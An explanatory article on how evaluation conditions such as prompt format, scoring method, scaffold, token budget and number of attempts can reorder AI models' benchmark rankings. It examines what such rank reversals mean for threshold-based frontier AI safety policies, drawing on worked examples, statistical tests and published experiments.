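# Rank Reversals Across Evaluation Conditions and Threshold-Based AI Safety Policies

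## Test conditions, model rankings and capability thresholds

A capability evaluation is a set of tasks for measuring what an AI model can do in some area, such as writing software, answering virology questions or breaking into computer systems. The result is usually a score showing the share of tasks the model solved. Developers, governments and customers use these scores to rank models. Developers of the most capable models also use them to decide how much protection a new model needs before release. Many of these developers have published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which tie stated levels of dangerous capability to safeguards.

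A model's score depends partly on how the model is tested. The same model may do better with a web browser than without one, or with ten attempts instead of one. The evaluation condition is everything about a test other than the model and the tasks. Changing it can raise or lower a score, and sometimes changes which of two models scores higher. If a safety policy bases obligations on scores or comparisons between models, the choice of condition can therefore determine whether an obligation applies.

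### What evaluators choose

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers most of the settings involved. This guide for outside testers was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It advises testers to record these settings with the results, since nobody can interpret or repeat the test without them.

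Even a simple test can be run in different ways. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. *Why benchmarking is hard*, an article by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests, compares four public software packages for running it. The wording of the instructions differs between all four. The default temperature, which sets how random the model's choice of words is, is 0 in one package, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth.

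The table lists the main conditions. Tokens are the fragments of words in which language models read and write.

| Condition | What the evaluator decides | How it can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Wording of the instructions, worked examples, answer format | The model may misread the task or answer in a form the grader rejects |
| Scoring rule | Exact match, software tests, or a second model as grader | Graders differ in which answers they accept |
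| Sampling settings | Chiefly temperature | Answers vary from run to run |
| Token budget | The most text, in tokens, that the model may read and write on a task | The model may run out before it finishes |
| Number of attempts | One try or several, and how to combine the results | More tries give more chances of a success |
| Tools | Command line, web search, file editor and so on | Some tasks are out of reach without them |
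| Scaffold | The software that runs the model through the task | It governs what the model sees at each step and when it stops |
| Safeguards | On or off | The model may refuse a task it could do |

The way a model is hosted is a test condition that is easy to overlook. Several companies may host the same openly available model, and one of them may run it at lower numerical precision or cut off long answers. The International Network warns that such versions can differ materially in capability. The Network also notes in its guide that answers vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how the provider groups requests for processing.

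### One coding task, step by step

Software tasks show most clearly where these choices arise, because a model works on them over many steps. Each task in SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, contains a problem report from the code-sharing site GitHub and a snapshot of the relevant project. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes two stages in a run. The model first produces a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The benchmark's scripts then apply the patch and run the project's tests.

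A language model by itself only takes in text and puts out text. It cannot open a file, and it has no memory between calls. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and controls when it stops. Many sources call this software a harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "harness" only for the loop that runs the model and "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions, but notes that usage varies.

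The scaffold begins by assembling a prompt. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines general instructions, a list of available tools, notes on which folders the model may change, and the task itself (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Codex also has model-specific instructions, so two models tested "in the same scaffold" may have received different prompts.

The model then generates its output token by token. Temperature and reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it responds, take effect at this step. The output is either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If it requests a command, the scaffold runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.

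Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a session in which a user asks the model to fix the failing tests for auth.ts. Each round trip through this loop counts as a turn. In the first turn, the model requests a test run, and three tests fail. In the second, it reads the file and the tests. In the third, it edits the file and requests another run, and all three tests pass. The model then writes a closing message without a tool request, which ends the loop. An operator can cap the number of turns that use tools. A cap of two would have stopped this session before the edit, and on a benchmark the model would have failed a task it could do.

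Longer jobs run into another limit, the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. Every turn lengthens the prompt, and near the limit some scaffolds compact the conversation by replacing its older part with a summary. The summary can omit instructions from early in the job. A scaffold that lacks compaction may run out of space in the window. Refusals can also end a run, and a grader that records only success and failure will count a refusal as inability.

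The last step is grading. A SWE-bench solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. The evaluator still has to decide how many attempts count. The usual measure, pass@k, is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^k. With *p* = 0.75 and three attempts, that chance is about 98%, which is the relevant figure for someone who can check each result and easily retry. The chance that all three attempts succeed is about 42%, which matters to a company whose product has to work every time.

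The survey in *SWE-MILE* (2026) shows that scaffolds for this kind of work differ considerably. The mini-SWE-agent scaffold gives the model only a command line. SWE-agent adds purpose-built commands for searching, viewing and editing files. Agentless replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence in which the model locates the fault, repairs it and checks the repair.

An invented example shows how such choices could reorder models. Suppose model A edits the code straight away, while model B runs the tests and reads the files before editing on its third turn. With a cap of two turns, A scores 40% and B scores 0%. With a cap of ten, A still scores 40% but B scores 80%. This is a rank reversal, in which one model scores above another under one condition and below it under a different one, by more than chance explains. Inter-scaffold reliability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how similarly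 two scaffolds rank the same group of models.

Both caps in that example are valid. Engineers at Anthropic argue that tight limits on computing resources during a test favour a model that writes lean code quickly, while generous limits favour one that brute-forces its way to a solution, and that both are legitimate things to test. The problem is reporting a single score without the limits.

### Elicitation

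Evaluators usually try to improve on a model's first score by rewording prompts, adding tools, raising budgets or improving the scaffold. This effort to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a test and the score it could reach with better elicitation. Nobody can measure this gap completely, because nobody knows the best possible setup, but testers can show that an earlier score was too low by getting a higher one.

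Elicitation can also produce scores that are too high. If testers adjust prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, the setup will be fitted to those questions. The International Network therefore recommends separate tasks for tuning and scoring. As a rough starting point, testers tune on 70 to 80% of the tasks and take the reported score from the other 20 to 30%, which they do not look at during tuning.

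### From a threat to an obligation

Safety frameworks connect test scores to developers' duties through several steps, and testing comes fairly late. The first step is a threat model, which describes who might use a model to cause severe harm and how. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses the example of a novice who tries to make a biological weapon. Experts consider what makes this difficult for a novice today, and one obstacle may be a lack of practical laboratory skill.

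The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous capability at which the policy requires safeguards, reports or a halt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the threshold at the point where access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. Such thresholds describe real-world effects and do not specify a test score.

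A developer could in principle set a threshold for risk itself, meaning the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that capability thresholds are preferred because a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. That advantage depends on evaluators being able to agree. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends risk thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion about a model. A capability threshold that leaves test conditions open can fail to meet that standard, because two competent teams may choose different scaffolds and get different results.

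Next the developer needs a proxy test, because nobody can try out the real event. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, breaks the biological concern into measurable outcomes. One is that the model supplies technically sound protocols, which a biology benchmark can give evidence of. Another is that it helps a bad actor plan, which an evaluator might gauge by the time saved. The Frontier Model Forum describes a more demanding option, in which novices work through a safe simulation of the threat with or without the model, and the evaluator compares the two groups' success. The evaluator has to choose the test conditions at this step, whether or not the threshold specifies them.

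People then judge whether the results, together with expert opinion and an allowance for measurement error, show that the model has reached the threshold. The finding that puts an obligation into effect is called the trigger. The obligation may be only a closer inspection, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists among the purposes of thresholds, or it may be stronger safeguards. According to another Frontier Model Forum report, some frameworks provide for a pause in deployment or further development until sufficient protections are in place.

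### Three kinds of trigger

Safety frameworks most commonly set a fixed capability level, and an obligation takes effect once a model can do some stated thing, however well other models do it. The phrase "relative to existing tools" sets a baseline for harm without making the model's rank matter. Better tools during testing might lift a model's score from just below the level that worries the evaluators to just above it, so the finding could change even if every model kept its place in the ranking.

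A comparative trigger depends on how a model performs relative to other models. The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual reasoning, in which a developer can treat a new model as acceptably safe if it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model that the developer judged safe without safeguards. The developer can also treat a new model as acceptably safe if it performs about as well as one made safe by particular safeguards, provided that the new model gets similar ones. Many developers also specify in advance how large an improvement over earlier models calls for a fuller assessment. A rank reversal can lead a developer to opposite conclusions about the same pair of models, because the new model may score below the reference model in one scaffold and above it in another.

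Other triggers use a proxy that requires no capability test. The main example, found in some laws, is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A developer can estimate it before the model exists. It does not depend on the choice of prompt or scaffold, so it also does not reflect any capability that a better scaffold adds after training.

Policies can combine these triggers. A developer might use a cheap comparison to decide which models go on to the expensive simulations, and a rank reversal in that comparison could keep a model from reaching them.

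### Which condition counts

If the conditions change the scores or their order, a policy needs a way to decide which condition counts. Guidance for evaluators bases that choice on the purpose of the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a system can do something from the claim that it outperforms another system. To show that a system can do something, a tester should use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. When comparing systems, the tester should keep tasks, scoring and budget fixed and run every system in the same scaffold or the same chosen set of scaffolds. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction. The International Network calls for identical scoring in every comparison, but whether to standardise prompts and settings depends on what the evaluator is trying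 to learn.

A comparative safety trigger is hard to fit into this scheme because it depends on both claims. The developer wants to know whether the new model is actually less capable than the reference model. If both models run in the same scaffold, the new model may look weaker only because the scaffold suits it badly. If each model runs in its own best scaffold, part of the measured difference may come from engineers having put more work into one scaffold than the other.

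The choice of test condition also depends on the threat model, because a novice using a chat window and a well-funded group that builds its own scaffold work under different conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to represent malicious actors with different technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. The threat model also affects whether to test with safeguards on, which shows what an ordinary user would get, or off, which shows what someone might get after defeating them. The Frontier Model Forum observes that elicitation techniques often improve quickly after a model's release, so attackers may be able to use capabilities some months later that were out of reach at launch.

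## Theory: when a change of conditions reorders models, and when that affects a threshold

Plant breeders face much the same problem as people who rank AI models. One maize variety may yield more than another on dry soil but less on wet soil, so the choice of field can decide which looks better. *The statistical analysis of multi-environment data* (Malosetti, Ribaut and van Eeuwijk, 2013) describes the usual way to analyse such results, which is to make a table with a row for each variety and a column for each environment, then split the value in each cell into parts.

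### Splitting a score into parts

With AI models in the rows and test conditions in the columns, the split is:

score of model *i* under condition *j* = overall average + *M*(*i*) + *C*(*j*) + *I*(*i*, *j*)

*M*(*i*) is the model effect, which is how far model *i*'s average over all conditions is above or below the overall average. *C*(*j*) is the condition effect, which is how much condition *j* raises or lowers the average score across models. *I*(*i*, *j*) is the interaction, which is the extra gain or loss specific to model *i* under condition *j*. Measured scores also contain random error, which is set aside for now.

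To find out which of two models leads, subtract B's score from A's under the same condition. The overall average and *C*(*j*) appear in both scores, so they cancel:

gap under condition *j* = [*M*(A) − *M*(B)] + [*I*(A, *j*) − *I*(B, *j*)]

If there is no interaction, the gap between two models is the same under every condition. A scaffold that adds the same number of points to every model's score, whether 15 or 40, therefore cannot reorder them. A reversal requires the interaction (the second bracket) to have the opposite sign to the average gap (the first bracket) and a larger magnitude under at least one condition.

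With only two conditions, the second bracket is +*d* under one and −*d* under the other, where *d* is half the change in the gap. The order reverses only if *d*, ignoring its sign, is larger than the average gap. The invented scores below illustrate the four patterns that Malosetti and colleagues distinguish.

| Pattern | A, without and with tools | B, without and with tools | Gap (A − B) | Average gap | Size of *d* |
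|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 50, 60 | 40, 50 | 10, 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Divergence | 50, 70 | 40, 50 | 10, 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Convergence | 50, 60 | 40, 56 | 10, 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Crossover | 50, 60 | 40, 66 | 10, −6 | 2 | 8 |

A stays ahead in three of the four patterns. According to *Genetic Dissection of Phosphorus Use Efficiency and Genotype-by-Environment Interaction in Maize*, breeders need only test in a few representative environments unless there is a crossover, in which case they have to test in every environment they care about. But nobody can know which pattern holds without testing under more than one condition.

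Which model is better on average also depends on which conditions are included. In the crossover row, A leads by 2 points on average. Adding a second tool-using condition with the same scores as the first puts B ahead by two-thirds of a point. Malosetti and colleagues warn that a variety's main effect depends in this way on the set of environments in the experiment. Researchers can use leaderboards that run many models in many scaffolds to estimate how large the effects and interactions are in practice, but those estimates also depend on which scaffolds are included.

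A common simplification treats each variety's performance as a straight-line function of the quality of the environment, with its own slope. In the maize data, the variety G045 does slightly better than G025 in an average environment, but G025 has a steeper slope (1.27 against 0.99) and does better in good environments. Similarly, an AI model that uses tools unusually well would have a steep slope. Two lines with different slopes always cross, but the crossing may lie outside the range tested. Evaluators who try only weak scaffolds can therefore find a stable ranking that a better scaffold would change.

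Percentage scales also produce interactions. A model at 95% has only five points left to gain, so almost any helpful condition will let a weaker model catch up a little. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a paper on measurement in psychology, explains that any interaction whose lines do not cross can be removed by some order-preserving rescaling. A narrowing gap may therefore reflect only the choice of scale, whereas a true reversal remains under any order-preserving rescaling of the final scores.

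### Repeated attempts

Varying the number of attempts can produce a large interaction. Suppose model A always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half. Model B solves each task with probability 0.2 on every attempt, independently of other attempts. A's pass@k is 50% for any k, and B's is 1 − 0.8^k.

| Attempts (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 36% |
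| 3 | 50% | 49% |
| 4 | 50% | 59% |
| 10 | 50% | 89% |

B leads from the fourth attempt onwards. This is consistent with the rule about rescaling, even though 1 − (1 − *p*)^k rises with *p* for every k, because the evaluator applies the formula to each task separately and then averages the results. An average of rescaled values need not keep the order of the original averages. With ten attempts, raising a task's success probability from 0 to 0.2 adds 89 points to the score on that task, while raising it from 0.2 to 1 adds only 11. A large k therefore favours B, which has some chance of success on every task.

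As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that a model has any chance of solving, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out. That share is 50% for A and 100% for B. The paper also proposes measuring the share of tasks that a model solves with at least a given reliability, and shows that a model that leads at every level of reliability also leads at every k. Neither model leads at every level here, because B solves more tasks at a reliability of 0.2 or below and A solves more at any higher level.

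Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, proves a related limit. As k grows, two models' pass@k curves can cross at most as many times as the models' distributions of success probabilities across tasks cross. In the example, those distributions cross once, so B stays ahead after the fourth attempt.

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes the option of ranking models by the chance that all k attempts succeed. A would then lead at every k, because it stays at 50% while B falls to 4% with two attempts and 0.16% with four. Someone trying to break into a computer usually knows when an attempt has worked, so pass@k suits that threat. Someone following a laboratory protocol may need weeks to find out, which reduces B's advantage from repeated attempts.

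### Token budgets

Curves over token budget cross in the same way. Each task requires some number of tokens from a given model, counted as infinite if the model would never solve it. The model's score at a given budget is the share of tasks whose requirement fits within that budget. One model's curve never falls below another's if it solves at least as large a share of tasks at every budget. Computer scientists who study the running times of algorithms call this condition stochastic domination, and *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) describes it as a very strong way of saying that one algorithm is at least as fast as another. The condition fails whenever one model solves more tasks at small budgets but soon reaches its ceiling, while the other needs more tokens and eventually solves more. This is why the two-turn and ten-turn caps in the earlier coding example produced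 a reversal.

Real models behave like this. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four open models with caps of 64 to 4,096 output tokens. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, Meta's LLaMA-3.3 70B led OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% with a cap of 256 tokens. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B scored 92.3% and no other model scored above 80.2%.

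They also report that models sometimes went from a right answer to a wrong one when the cap rose, even after they excluded answers that the cap had cut off. They attribute this to overthinking, which is doubtful because the cap only cuts text off and the tests ran at temperature zero. A model that finished within 512 tokens should therefore write the same answer when allowed 1,024. Small variations in how the provider ran the models seem at least as likely a cause.

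Conditions can interact with each other as well as with the models. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers, with the base model it came from. On the same 1,000 problems, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 64 when each answer could run to 8,000 tokens. When the limit was 32,000, the base model overtook it. At the lower limit, the base model ran out of tokens on 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for the trained model, and the scoring counted unfinished answers as wrong. An evaluator who kept the lower limit and varied only the number of attempts would have concluded that the order was stable.

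### Telling a reversal from noise

Scores vary by chance, and on small tests they vary a lot. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from all the tasks it could have contained. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 7 points for 50 tasks and a score near 50%. If two such models are each tested on their own sample of tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(7² + 7²), or about 10 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 20 points either side of the measured difference. So if model A scores 55% and model B scores 45% on such a test, B could still be the better model.

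Apparent reversals are therefore easy to produce. Suppose A is 5 points better than B under both of two conditions, and an evaluator draws 50 fresh tasks for each. Under the usual normal approximation, B will score higher in any one condition about 31% of the time. The two conditions will give opposite orders roughly 43% of the time, even with no interaction between model and condition. For two equally capable models, the orders will differ about half the time.

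Giving both models the same tasks reduces the error of the gap between their scores, because difficulty that affects both models cancels out. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the error of the gap on 50 tasks falls from 10 points to about 7. Miller recommends such paired comparisons wherever they are practical. He also warns that treating related questions as independent understates the error. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large once he allowed for the grouping. Coding tasks from a single software project may well have the same problem.

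McNemar's test is the standard paired test for results that are either right or wrong. It uses only the tasks that exactly one model solves, since the others do not help to separate the models. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only A solves and *c* the number that only B solves. The usual statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*). If the models were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour A as B. For small samples, an exact version of the test computes the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this version to compare two language models on Yiddish.

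If A alone solves nine of 50 tasks and B alone solves three, A is 12 points ahead. But a fair coin tossed twelve times gives a split at least as uneven as nine to three about 15% of the time, so the evidence that A is better is weak. If instead A alone solves six and B alone solves none, the lead is still 12 points, but the probability drops to 3%. How well the test can detect a difference therefore depends on how often the models agree as well as on the number of tasks, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains.

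A reversal requires A to be reliably ahead under one condition and B to be reliably ahead under another. Evidence that the gap changed is not enough, since the gap can shrink without the order changing. Nor is it enough for A to lead clearly under one condition and trail slightly under the other. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 40.9% to 27.8% with 1,024 tokens, while GPT-OSS 20B led by 51.0% to 50.0% with 4,096 tokens. The second lead is not statistically significant (McNemar's test, *p* = 0.89), so the data show the gap closing but do not establish a reversal.

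Testing many comparisons at once requires an even stricter standard, because some differences will look large by chance. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. After correction for the 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant. Yang applied a similar standard to pass@k curves, requiring both an early lead and a later deficit to hold up in a test covering the whole range of k. Of nine published pairs of base and trained models, tested with the usual limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, one narrowly met this standard, and none did after correction for the number of pairs.

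The other curves may still cross. For one pair whose curves crossed visibly, Yang estimated that the test had only a 14% chance of confirming a crossing of the fitted size, even with 1,000 problems and 256 answers to each from each model. Adding problems would have helped more than adding answers. In another case, about a million answers gave an 88% chance of detecting the trained model's deficit when spread over 4,000 problems, but only 49% when spread over 1,000. Dangerous-capability tests with a few dozen tasks are much less able to detect reversals, so a stable order on one of them is poor evidence that none exists.

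### Reversals and threshold errors

A threshold error occurs when a test puts a model on one side of a fixed capability threshold, but the condition the policy is concerned with would put it on the other. Suppose, in another invented example, that evaluators treat a score of 60% on a test as the sign of dangerous capability. They test with a weak scaffold, while a capable attacker would use a strong one.

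| Case | A, weak and strong scaffold | B, weak and strong scaffold | Does the order reverse? | Does the weak test miss a model above 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rise | 50, 65 | 47, 62 | No | Yes, both |
| Reversal below the threshold | 30, 35 | 20, 45 | Yes | No |
| Reversal above the threshold | 70, 75 | 65, 85 | Yes | No |
| Reversal across the threshold | 50, 55 | 40, 70 | Yes | Yes, B |

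Reversals and threshold errors can each occur without the other because, in the formula, the condition effect *C*(*j*) cancels out of the gap between two models but remains in each model's score. A set of scaffolds could have an inter-scaffold reliability of 1, with every model in the same place in every ranking, while the weaker scaffolds understated every model's score by 15 points. That would be a serious failure for a fixed threshold, and a study of rank stability would not detect it. Conversely, a large reversal among models that are all far below the threshold does not change any obligations.

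The first kind of problem occurs in actual policies even when only one model is involved. In the log of changes to its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) lists an admission from October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. The company judged the risk of substantial underestimation to be low. Whether that judgement was right depends on how much the missing techniques would have raised the score and how far the score was below the threshold, not on the model's ranking.

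Evaluators could try to remove the uniform error by replacing the 60% threshold with a reference model's score under the same condition. *C*(*j*) then cancels, so a weak scaffold that holds back both models equally doesn't affect the comparison. But because the trigger now depends on how the two models compare, interactions can change whether it is met. Any mistake about the reference model also carries over to the new model. If evaluators cleared the reference model using a scaffold that was too weak, a new model might score below it with every scaffold and still be dangerous.

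### Where order itself matters

Reversals affect safety policy where an obligation, or the decision to test at all, depends on which model is ahead. This happens in at least four ways.

Quick tests often decide which model gets a full assessment. Suppose a developer can run only one full assessment and screens models A and B from the earlier example with a single attempt per task. A is chosen because it scores 50% and B scores 20%, even though B is the one that would solve 89% given ten attempts. The error is hard to discover later because B never gets the assessment that would have revealed it. Wrongly choosing a model for full assessment, by contrast, only takes some testing time. It therefore makes sense to fully assess any model whose deficit is smaller than the shift that a change of condition plus noise could plausibly produce, even if several turn out to be harmless.

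Comparative triggers depend on order by design. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, a publicly released model gets its own published risk analysis if the company finds it "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The drafters quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* say that the European Union's definition of systemic risk also depends on a comparison, covering capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. When a new model is compared with a whole group, the model it has to beat may also change with the condition. Suppose that two earlier models score 60% and 50% without tools but 65% and 75% with them, and that a lead of 10 points counts as significant. A new model that scores 55% without tools and 90% with them trails the first model by 5 points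 without tools and leads the second by 15 with them. The required margin protects against small reversals and chance results, but not against an interaction of that size.

Some rules instead relieve a model of a duty because it is no stronger, or no more dangerous, than one that has already been assessed. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the EU's code waives the publication of certain summaries for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". If the absence of a significant difference is enough to qualify, noise favours the developer. With 50 tasks for each model and no pairing, a new model that is truly 10 points more capable will show a significant lead only about one time in six. A tie on such a test is compatible with a true lead of nearly 20 points. A sounder rule would fix the largest acceptable lead in advance and require the whole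 confidence interval for the lead to lie below it, under each relevant condition. It should also keep the original model as the reference. If each exempt model could become the reference for the next, ten steps of 2 points each would add up to 20 points without a fresh assessment.

Finally, a developer may argue that releasing a model adds little to the danger because rivals already offer something similar. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis, and its policy requires a comparison with competitors' capabilities and protections if such an argument helps to justify going ahead when the industry-wide risk is high. The argument depends on the difference between the new model's score and that of the best available rival, under the conditions that an attacker could create. Because attackers choose their own scaffolds, a clear lead for the new model in even one realistic condition, on tasks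 that matter for serious harm, undermines the argument.

A model with a lower average may solve tasks that the leader cannot, so even a stable second place does not prove the claim. On GPQA-Diamond with 4,096 tokens, Guedes de Souza and Panisson calculated that choosing the right model for each question would beat the best single model by 27.8 points. Lucky guesses inflate that figure, since the questions are multiple-choice and four models get four chances to guess correctly. But an attacker with access to several models and some way of checking their work can combine them, so comparing average scores may understate what one more release makes possible.

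## Experiments that vary prompts, scoring, attempts and token budgets

Researchers can look for rank reversals directly by keeping the models and tasks fixed and changing one setting at a time. The experiments in this section change the prompt, scoring method, token budget or number of attempts. Most use small open models, which anyone can download and run thousands of times. One, by the UK's AI Security Institute, uses models that were among the most capable in early 2026.

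### Prompt format and scoring

Evaluators make few decisions when they run a multiple-choice test, but those decisions can change which model ranks first. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) gave 12 open models, ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters, the same 3,679 four-option questions in 26 ways. The questions came from four benchmarks.

In 24 of the configurations, which combined four prompt formats with six orders of the options, the model wrote its answer. The other two used likelihood scoring, in which the software calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, averaged over the option's tokens, and treats the most probable option as the model's choice.

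| Configurations | Models ranked first | Winning scores |
|---|---|---|
| Options labelled "A." (6) | gemma4-31b in all six | 87–89% |
| Options labelled "(A)" (6) | gemma4-31b in all six | 81–82% |
| Options labelled "A)", with an instruction to read carefully (6) | gemma4-31b in four, qwen3-14b in two | 74–75% |
| Options labelled "1." (6) | qwen3-14b in all six | 60–63% |
| Likelihood scoring (2) | llama3.3-70b in one, mixtral-8x7b in the other | 61% |

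Four models came first at least once, but two of them did so only narrowly: llama3.3-70b won its configuration by one question and mixtral-8x7b won by three. When Parupudi left out the TruthfulQA benchmark, the number of winners fell to three. The reversal between gemma4-31b and qwen3-14b is much firmer. gemma4-31b always beat the runner-up by at least 158 questions with the first two formats, while qwen3-14b always won by at least 91 with numbered options.

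This reversal probably has little to do with what the models know. With the options in one order, gemma4-31b scored 88% when they were lettered and no more than 53% when they were numbered. Parupudi cut off every reply after eight tokens and used a simple program to find a letter or digit in it. If the program found none, the answer counted as wrong, so a model that began with an explanation could be marked wrong before it reached the correct answer. The program also converted replies to capitals before looking for a letter, so it could mistake the word "a" for answer A. The published data include how often replies were unreadable, but the analysis does not separate those replies from wrong answers.

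An evaluator who read some of the replies would notice the problem and fix the prompt, which is a basic form of elicitation. Much of the reversal might then disappear, but it would remain in an automated screen whose output nobody reads.

Likelihood scoring changed the ranking even more, although it involves no written reply that could be misread. Under the two likelihood configurations, gemma4-31b fell to ninth and tenth place, while mixtral-8x7b, which was eleventh under Parupudi's reference configuration ("A." labels and the original option order), placed in the top two both times. Written answers better reflect the threat, because people who misuse a model read what it writes. But widely used test software uses likelihood scoring by default, so a developer could compare a new model's written answers with an older model's published score without knowing that the two were scored differently.

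Parupudi used Kendall's correlation to compare whole rankings. It is the number of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The average correlation with the reference ranking was 0.42, so changing the configuration reversed about 29% of the 66 pairs on average. Some of those pairs were almost tied to begin with, but gemma4-31b, which led llama3.3-70b by 4.8 points, also fell behind it in eight of the 26 configurations. mixtral-8x7b, which led llama3.2-3b by 8.2 points, stayed ahead in all 26.

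Parupudi also argues that the models' order comes almost entirely from "fragile" questions, which a model gets right in some configurations and wrong in others. Neighbours in the ranking were tied or nearly tied on the questions that both answered consistently. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a question counts as consistent only if the model is right or wrong all 26 times. A model that guessed independently among four options would be wrong all 26 times only about 0.06% of the time. If one model knows an answer and the other guesses, the question will therefore almost always count as fragile, even though it is good evidence that the first model knows more.

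### Small token budgets

Guedes de Souza and Panisson ran the most direct test of whether token limits change how models rank. They tested four open models on three benchmarks, with seven caps on output from 64 to 4,096 tokens, for a total of 56,476 runs. At selected caps, they used McNemar's test to compare the two leading models. The earlier example of crossing curves on school mathematics came from this study.

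| Benchmark | Token cap | Leader | Runner-up | Significant lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6% | Yes |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | Qwen-3 32B, 91.7% | Yes |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.2% | Yes |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 67.1% | No (*p* = 0.11) |
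| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 512 | LLaMA-3 8B, 21.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 13.6% | Yes, at the 5% level |
| GPQA-Diamond | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8% | Yes |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 50.0% | No (*p* = 0.89) |

Only GSM8K shows a convincing reversal, although the paper's summary describes significant ones on all three benchmarks. On GSM8K, LLaMA-3.3 70B was 14 points ahead of GPT-OSS 20B at 256 tokens and 17 points behind at 4,096. LLaMA had nearly reached its highest score by 512 tokens, while GPT-OSS kept improving. On MATH-500, only the lead at the lower token budget is reliable.

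On GPQA-Diamond, the smallest model led at 512 tokens and LLaMA-3.3 70B was well ahead at 1,024, which is formally a reversal too. At 512 tokens, however, both models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, because unfinished answers count as wrong. The result therefore reflects which model finished sooner more than which knew more science.

Truncation affects the higher caps as well. With 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, still ran out of tokens on 59.7% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, compared with 0.5% for LLaMA-3.3 70B. On MATH-500 at that cap, GPT-OSS 20B had the highest overall score, but Qwen-3 32B scored highest, at 86.7%, on the problems that all four models finished. This suggests that a larger cap could have changed the order again, though it does not prove that Qwen-3 32B was the best of the four, because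 the problems they all finished may be unusually easy.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson checked whether their findings held when they counted only finished answers. GPT-OSS 20B kept its lead on GSM8K at 4,096 tokens, with 95.9% against 93.2% for Qwen-3 32B. They report this check only at 4,096 tokens, so LLaMA-3.3 70B's lead at 256 tokens may reflect only brevity. Brevity has some value to a company that pays for every token, but a malicious user has little reason to stop a model after 256 tokens.

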